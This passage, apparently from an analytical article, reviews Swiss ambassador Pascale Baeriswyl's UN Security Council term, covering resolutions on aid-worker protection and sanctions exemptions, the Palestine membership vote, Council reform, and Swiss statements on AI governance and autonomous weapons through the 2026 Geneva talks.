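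Council members disagreed about what the text means, despite the near-unanimous vote. Paragraph 2 calls on states "to respect and to ensure respect" for international humanitarian law. Algeria read this as a responsibility of the whole international community to make all parties obey the law. The United States praised the resolution for avoiding any suggestion that states have a legal duty to ensure that others comply. Both countries could vote for the paragraph because its wording allows either reading. Russia thanked the Swiss for accepting many of its proposals but objected to the passages on international courts and on gender. It also complained that Western delegations had blocked its wording on humanitarian access.

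The resolution had unusually broad support outside the Council, and the UN (2024) counted 97 co-sponsors besides Switzerland. The Secretary-General delivered his recommendations in November 2024. But the resolution created no new court or penalty, and Sierra Leone pointed out that attacks had continued with few consequences after ten earlier resolutions. Speakers at the May meeting said 262 aid workers had been killed in Gaza since October 2023. By 18 December Switzerland cited more than 330, according to the FDFA's *Switzerland’s seat on the UN Security Council* (2025). The resolution gave diplomats a text to cite and the Council a regular report, but there is no sign that it made aid workers safer in its first months.

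### Resolution 2761 on aid and sanctions

The third negotiation brought a more definite legal change. When the UN freezes an armed group's assets, it also forbids others to provide the group with money or goods. An aid organisation working in territory the group controls may have to pay fees or buy supplies there, which risks breaking the sanctions. Banks may refuse to transfer its money for the same reason.

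In December 2022, just before Switzerland joined, the Council exempted humanitarian work from the asset freezes in all UN sanctions regimes. For the sanctions against Islamic State and al-Qaida, the exemption was to last only two years, so Switzerland and the United States submitted a draft in early December 2024 that kept it in force (UN Security Council, *Switzerland and United States of America*, 2024).

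The negotiators had to reassure members who wanted to monitor how organisations used the exemption. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator already briefed the sanctions committees on it. To meet Russian concerns, the drafters specified that these briefings should cover the effect on the people receiving aid, and France obtained a requirement to hold them regularly, according to Security Council Report (2024).

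Baeriswyl presented the draft on 6 December, according to the UN Security Council's French record, *Questions d'ordre général relatives aux sanctions* (2024). All fifteen members voted for it. The United States held the presidency that month, and its representative named Switzerland as co-penholder in the statement after the vote.

Resolution 2761 removed the exemption's expiry date, so aid organisations and their banks no longer have to plan for it to lapse. Switzerland estimated that over 100 million people were in need in the areas concerned. The sanctions remain, as does the monitoring meant to stop terrorist groups from exploiting the exemption, according to UN Press' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2761 (2024), Security Council Approves Continued Humanitarian Exemption* (2024). In its statement before the vote, published on A Plus for Peace (2024), the Swiss website for the Council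 term, Switzerland acknowledged that getting every state to apply the exemption would take more work. Of the three texts, this one had the clearest effect, although it made permanent an exemption that the Council had adopted before Switzerland joined.

### Gaza and Palestine's application for membership

Gaza divided the Council for most of the term. In March 2024 the Council demanded a ceasefire there for the first time, in a resolution that all ten elected members had drafted. The EDA calls this the first resolution that the elected members submitted together. The warring parties did not comply. The United States later vetoed a second joint draft, which the other fourteen members supported.

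Palestine's application for full UN membership left Switzerland more exposed. The General Assembly can admit a state only if the Council recommends it. On 18 April 2024, twelve members voted for the recommendation, the United States vetoed it, and Switzerland and the United Kingdom abstained.

The Federal Council had set the Swiss position at a special meeting, and the FDFA had to consult the presidents of parliament's two foreign affairs committees. The only other such consultation during the term concerned a security mission to Haiti. The government reasoned that, with the region so unstable, admission would not help peace efforts at that stage. The argument's weakness is that it makes Palestine's membership depend on progress towards peace, which Palestine cannot achieve alone.

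Swiss politicians pressed the government on the wider conflict as well. Nicolas Walder, a Green member of parliament, had asked it to call for an immediate ceasefire, and the canton of Geneva submitted an initiative for Switzerland to recognise a Palestinian state. Although recognition is separate from UN membership, Geneva's proposal conflicted with the policy of waiting. Switzerland was less hesitant on legal questions, and in December 2024 it told the Council that Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory was illegal and had to end as soon as possible.

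### The final report and Council reform

On 14 March 2025 the FDFA presented its final report to the Federal Council. It assessed the term against four priorities the government had set in 2022: building sustainable peace, protecting civilians, making the Security Council more effective and addressing climate security. The ministry judged the term positively overall, citing resolutions 2730 and 2761, references to climate risks in seven resolutions, and better procedures for people who want the UN to remove them from a sanctions list.

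The ministry was assessing its own work, and it selected the results because they were successes. It mainly criticised the Council. In 2024 the members adopted 46 resolutions, the fewest since 1991. Over the two years they held 79 meetings on Ukraine without concrete results, and permanent members cast 15 vetoes, seven by Russia, six by the United States and two by China. The ministry also conceded some limits to Switzerland's influence. The elected members were not always united, more ambitious proposals on working methods failed without the consent of the veto powers, and foreign media coverage was too thin to have changed Switzerland's image abroad.

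Baeriswyl told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the Security Council's main task is to prevent war and that it "is not fulfilling its purpose", according to SwissCommunity's *Switzerland in the UN Security Council*. In 2024 she told *Le Temps* that the Council needed reform but was a "mirror of the current geopolitical situation" and remained the place where states have to talk to each other.

The veto figures support her up to a point, because the Council failed mostly where the interests of the great powers conflicted, but the veto itself also matters. Switzerland has responded by asking states to use their votes with restraint. It coordinates a group of 27 countries that drew up a code of conduct. Signatories promise not to vote against draft resolutions meant to prevent genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. More than two thirds of UN members have signed, including France and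 the United Kingdom. All 15 vetoes came from the three permanent members that have not signed.

Switzerland also took part in the Council's first full revision of its working methods guide since 2017. Members adopted the revision in December 2024, and as a result the Council's annual report now specifically records the use of the veto.

### From New York to Strasbourg

Switzerland's term on the Council ended at the end of 2024, but non-members can still speak in its open debates. In 2025 and 2026, Baeriswyl spoke in these debates on behalf of groups of states about the Council's working methods and the protection of civilians.

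The government then appointed her Permanent Representative to the Council of Europe, to succeed the retiring Claude Wild. The FDFA called the move a regular transfer under its rule that diplomats change posts periodically, Swissinfo reported. It chose Frank Grütter, the ambassador in Singapore and a former head of the ministry's UN Division, to replace her in New York. Some websites still describe her as ambassador to the UN, although the September 2026 start date for her Strasbourg post and her teaching in Basel has passed.

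## Swiss statements on artificial intelligence in the Security Council

On 18 July 2023, in the first year of Switzerland's term, Baeriswyl spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) at a Security Council meeting. It was the Council's first formal meeting on AI, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, although China had hosted an informal meeting on emerging technologies in 2021. The United Kingdom, which held the presidency, had chosen the subject. Before the members spoke, the Council heard from Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

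Switzerland was interested in AI before it joined the Council. At the meeting, the representative of the United Arab Emirates recalled that the UAE and Switzerland had asked Guterres five years earlier to set up a group on the threats and opportunities of AI. Guterres then created the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation.

Baeriswyl was presenting her government's position. The FDFA published the speech in Switzerland's *Briefing sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) as a Swiss statement "read by" her. The text does not show which ideas came from her and which from the ministries in Bern.

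### The speech of 18 July 2023

Baeriswyl opened by quoting Ameca, a humanoid robot, which had told a journalist two weeks earlier at the AI for Good summit in Geneva that it was "only a matter of time" before thousands of robots like it were making a difference. She then said that AI can and must serve peace, and that it is up to people whether it benefits or harms humanity. She went on to make three proposals, which appear in the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

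She first called for a common framework for everyone who develops or uses AI, including governments, companies, civil society and researchers. She said existing international law, including the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights, applies to AI, so the technology does not exist in a "normative vacuum". Switzerland would support all UN efforts to reaffirm and clarify that law. It also wanted to develop prohibitions and restrictions on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

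She also wanted AI to be centred on human beings. Ethical considerations should guide its development and use, and governments, companies and individuals should have clear responsibility and accountability. She quoted Zeng's remark that AI "should never, ever pretend to be human". Zeng had criticised chatbots for using phrases such as "I think" when the model contains no "I". Ameca's sentence at the start of Baeriswyl's speech began with "I believe", the kind of phrase Zeng had criticised.

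In her third proposal, which concerned data, Baeriswyl argued that AI is only as reliable as its data. She said its advice on peace and security will be bad if the data contain prejudices, for example about gender, or do not represent the place where people use the system. For instance, a program that learned from news reports might underestimate violence in a region with few journalists. She said developers and users were responsible for preventing such errors, but did not say who should check the data or what should happen if the data fail the check.

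She asked the Council to monitor developments in AI and any threat they pose to peace. She also asked it to follow the General Assembly's work on the legal framework, and to encourage the UN Secretariat and peace missions to use AI in innovative and responsible ways. These requests were modest compared with two other ideas, neither of which she endorsed in her speech. Guterres had welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, inspired by models such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Zeng had suggested a Council working group.

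Her examples came mostly from Switzerland. ETH Zurich, the federal institute of technology, was developing a prototype AI-assisted analysis tool for the UN Operations and Crisis Centre to explore how AI could help protect civilians and peacekeepers. Switzerland had also launched the Swiss Call for Trust and Transparency, in which academics, companies and diplomats were to look for quick and practical answers to the risks of AI. Her delegation had used AI for its debate on trust during the May 2023 presidency, and in an exhibition on digital dilemmas with the International Committee of the Red Cross.

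The Swiss statements on AI of December 2023, December 2024 and September 2025 do not mention the ETH tool or the Swiss Call, and give newer examples. According to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on “Unlocking the Potential of Science for Peace and Security”*, ETH data scientist Sascha Langenbach was due to speak at a Swiss meeting in May 2024, possibly on how machine learning can predict the problems facing peace operations. This suggests that the university was still working on the subject, but it does not suggest that the crisis centre adopted the prototype.

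### How far existing law goes

The legal argument is the core of the speech, and the subject was familiar to Baeriswyl, a former vice-director of the Directorate of International Law. The argument works because international law places duties on states and people, whatever tools they use. An army must distinguish civilians from fighters, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. These duties apply whether an officer picks a target from a map or a program suggests it. Otherwise a state could escape its obligations by automating a decision. Brazil and Ecuador also insisted at the meeting that international law governs the use of AI.

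Existing law also applies before anyone fires a weapon, because Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. In a later Council debate, Mexico asked for such reviews whenever a state builds AI into a weapon system, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

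But it can be unclear who is accountable when something goes wrong. Suppose a program marks a vehicle as a military target, an officer approves the strike, and the vehicle turns out to be carrying a family. The state is responsible for its armed forces whatever equipment they use, but finding an individual guilty is much harder. The officer may have had no reason to doubt the program, the commander may have approved a system that passed its tests, and the developers may not have known how the army would use it. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a court might convict none of them.

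Brazil's ambassador quoted a principle that states had adopted in 2019, under which humans must keep responsibility for weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principle does not specify which human is accountable. Baeriswyl called for clear accountability and named governments, companies and individuals, but she also did not say how responsibility should be divided among them.

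Speed is the other difficulty. If a system proposes sixty targets an hour, an officer who must approve each one has an average of one minute to check it. The officer is formally in control, but may in practice only be confirming the system's proposals. Zeng told the Council that human control has to be adequate and effective, and warned against overloading the people who exercise it. In September 2025 Singapore's foreign minister told the Council that current wars already involve so many targets to identify that human fingers are often not on the triggers.

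In the same debate, Switzerland conceded that the speed of AI-based decisions "can defy human control" and that responsibility for illegal or harmful consequences may be unclear (Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations, *Intelligence artificielle et paix et sécurité internationales*, 2025). It nevertheless repeated that AI is not developing in a legal vacuum. These positions are compatible because a rule can apply to a situation and still be very hard to enforce.

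In 2023, Baeriswyl wanted states to clarify existing law and, for autonomous weapons, to add to it.

### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva decision of 2026

States negotiate on autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or limits particular kinds of arms. The Swiss formula of "prohibitions and restrictions" resembles the two-tier approach of banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. At the July 2023 meeting, Ecuador wanted to prohibit these weapons wherever sufficient human control is impossible. The United States instead promoted a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Guterres announced that he would call for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban systems that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law.

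The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the obvious occasion to start negotiating a protocol. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven countries wanted the draft a year earlier. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni was the designated president of the conference and held the preparatory consultations with Schialer.

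On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject, Løvold reported. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted almost a hundred governments in favour of binding rules. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC appealed to states that week to act and preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

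But the convention works by consensus, so each of its 128 parties can block a decision. The delegates failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The talks broke down over Russian objections early on 21 November, after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. The conference then adopted a weaker mandate for states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, which may contain no legal obligations.

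Work on the subject will therefore continue, but states have missed the 2026 target, and any of them can still block a binding text. Because the prohibitions Baeriswyl supported in 2023 do not exist yet, general humanitarian law remains the main legal limit on these weapons, which makes her other argument more important in practice.

### Doubts about the Council as a forum

Three members questioned in July 2023 whether the Security Council should be dealing with AI in this way. Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, said that companies had developed AI mostly for civilian purposes and that its peaceful uses would probably affect societies most. He called it premature to treat AI mainly as a security matter and warned the Council not to "overly securitize the topic". He preferred the General Assembly, where all states have a seat, for a long-term discussion. Ghana also thought that the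 Council should not draft principles alone, because the other UN members have an equal stake in the result.

Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, went further. He saw no concrete arguments yet for a link between AI and international security, and expected the necessary expert discussion to take years. He had asked an AI system whether AI threatened peace, and read out an answer that listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He then called the connection "somewhat artificial" and claimed that the AI agreed with him, although its answer supported the opposite view.

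His more serious objection was that the Council would duplicate the work of specialised bodies already discussing these subjects, including the Geneva group on autonomous weapons. The outcome of November 2026 weakens this argument, because Russia could prevent a mandate for a treaty in the Geneva group. The Security Council would not have been an easier route, because Russia has a veto there. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions generally do not bind states.

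Baeriswyl's position on who should write the rules was close to Brazil's and Ghana's, since she wanted the Council to follow the Assembly's work on the legal framework. She disagreed with Russia about the Council's task. If AI can threaten peace, the Council has to stay informed about it because it is responsible for peace, even if others draft the law. China, which shared many of Russia's complaints about Western technology policy, also thought the Council could study the effects of AI in conflicts.

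### Later Swiss statements

Switzerland spoke on the subject five more times over roughly the next two years. Its known speakers were Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis and Thomas Gürber, the FDFA's deputy state secretary.

| Date | Meeting | Swiss speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Formal meeting on AI | Baeriswyl |
| 19 December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting on AI and disinformation | Not named in the published text |
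| 17 May 2024 | Arria-formula meeting on science | Gürber |
| 21 October 2024 | Formal meeting on science | Cassis |
| 19 December 2024 | Formal meeting on AI | Gürber |
| 25 September 2025 | Open debate on AI | Gürber |

An Arria-formula meeting is an informal meeting that one or more Council members call outside the official agenda. They can use it to raise a new subject and invite outside experts, but it produces no Council decision.

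The United Arab Emirates and Albania called the December 2023 meeting. In its statement, *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), Switzerland expanded on the disinformation example from July. It warned that false stories endanger peacekeepers and aid organisations, and said that some areas need regulation. It also insisted that measures against disinformation respect freedom of expression, including for ideas that shock and disturb. As a practical example, it cited Bot Dog, an algorithm that detects hate speech, which the women's organisation Alliance F created with ETH and the University of Zurich. The project behind Bot Dog later helped media companies moderate their comment columns.

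Switzerland convened the May 2024 meeting to discuss how the Council could make better use of science. According to Security Council Report, the Swiss concept note recommended using data science, including machine learning, for analysis and planning. A Plus for Peace reported that Gürber told the members they needed "a longer-term view" even in difficult times, and that scientists could supply the reliable facts on which trust between states depends. The discussion had moved from the dangers of AI towards its use as a tool for the UN.

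Cassis chaired the meeting of 21 October 2024, during the second Swiss presidency. Two Swiss researchers, Jocelyne Bloch and Grégoire Courtine, described implants that help paralysed people walk. One implant records brain activity, AI decodes the intended movement, and a second implant stimulates the spinal cord. Cassis also spoke of military uses, such as giving soldiers greater endurance and less sensitivity to pain, and of AI that allows "ultra-fast decision-making", according to the United Nations' *At Security Council Briefing, Experts Voice Concern over Impact of Scientific Developments* (2024). China's representative said the wars in Gaza and Lebanon had already shown the destruction that AI-driven algorithms can cause. Guyana's representative warned against letting developers test such tools on the developing world.

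That day the Council adopted a presidential statement that Switzerland had drafted and negotiated with the other members. The Swiss FDFA's *Opportunities and risks of science for peace and security* (2024) calls it the first on the impact of scientific developments on peace and security. The text, the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), does not mention AI by name. The members recognised that science can both help and endanger peace, and said that scientific developments must be consistent with international law. They committed the Council to taking scientific advances into account more systematically, "where appropriate, and in line with its mandate".

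Switzerland later cited this as proof of the Council's determination, leaving out the qualification. The text sets no deadline and creates no working group or regular report, so the members can decide each time whether science is relevant. Diplomats can cite it when they want to put a new technology on the agenda, which is a useful but small result.

On 19 December 2024, days before the Swiss term ended, Gürber read a statement at a meeting chaired by the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. The statement made more detailed demands than the 2023 speech. According to Switzerland's *L'intelligence artificielle et le maintien de la paix et de la sécurité* (2024), the Council should promote safeguards throughout the life cycle of AI systems, including two essential ones: checking the systems' effects on human rights and keeping them under human oversight. The French original uses *contrôle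 humain*, which can mean human oversight or human control. The difference matters for weapons, because a person can oversee a system without being able to stop it in time.

Gürber also said that the countries leading in AI, some of which sit on the Council, bear a particular responsibility. He presented a new tool, made by Switzerland and the Geneva-based DiploFoundation, that uses AI to search and analyse data from ten Council meetings. He called international law an "immutable framework" for AI, an unfortunate choice of words for a government that supported new prohibitions on autonomous weapons. Two months earlier, the Swiss FDFA had put it better, writing that states should strengthen or develop the rules as required.

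Baeriswyl was still ambassador in New York during the open debate of September 2025, but the published Swiss statement does not name the speaker. In the United Nations transcript, the chair gives the floor to "Thomas Quiber, Deputy State Secretary of Switzerland". "Quiber" is evidently a mishearing of Gürber, who held that post at the previous meeting. The July 2023 speech is therefore the only one of the six Swiss contributions that can be attributed to Baeriswyl by name.

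The 2025 statement also introduced Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland. About 40 per cent of its training data are in languages other than English, and Switzerland hoped this would reduce cultural divisions and help prevent conflicts. Openness makes a model easier to examine, but the link to preventing conflicts is only a hope. Gürber also asked the Council to build on other UN work on AI without duplicating it, which partly addressed Russia's 2023 objection.

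The most substantial addition was the convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, where Baeriswyl has since become ambassador. Switzerland had facilitated the negotiations, and cited the treaty as a good example because it sets binding standards on transparency and non-discrimination. But the convention excludes national defence, so it does not provide the missing rules on autonomous weapons.
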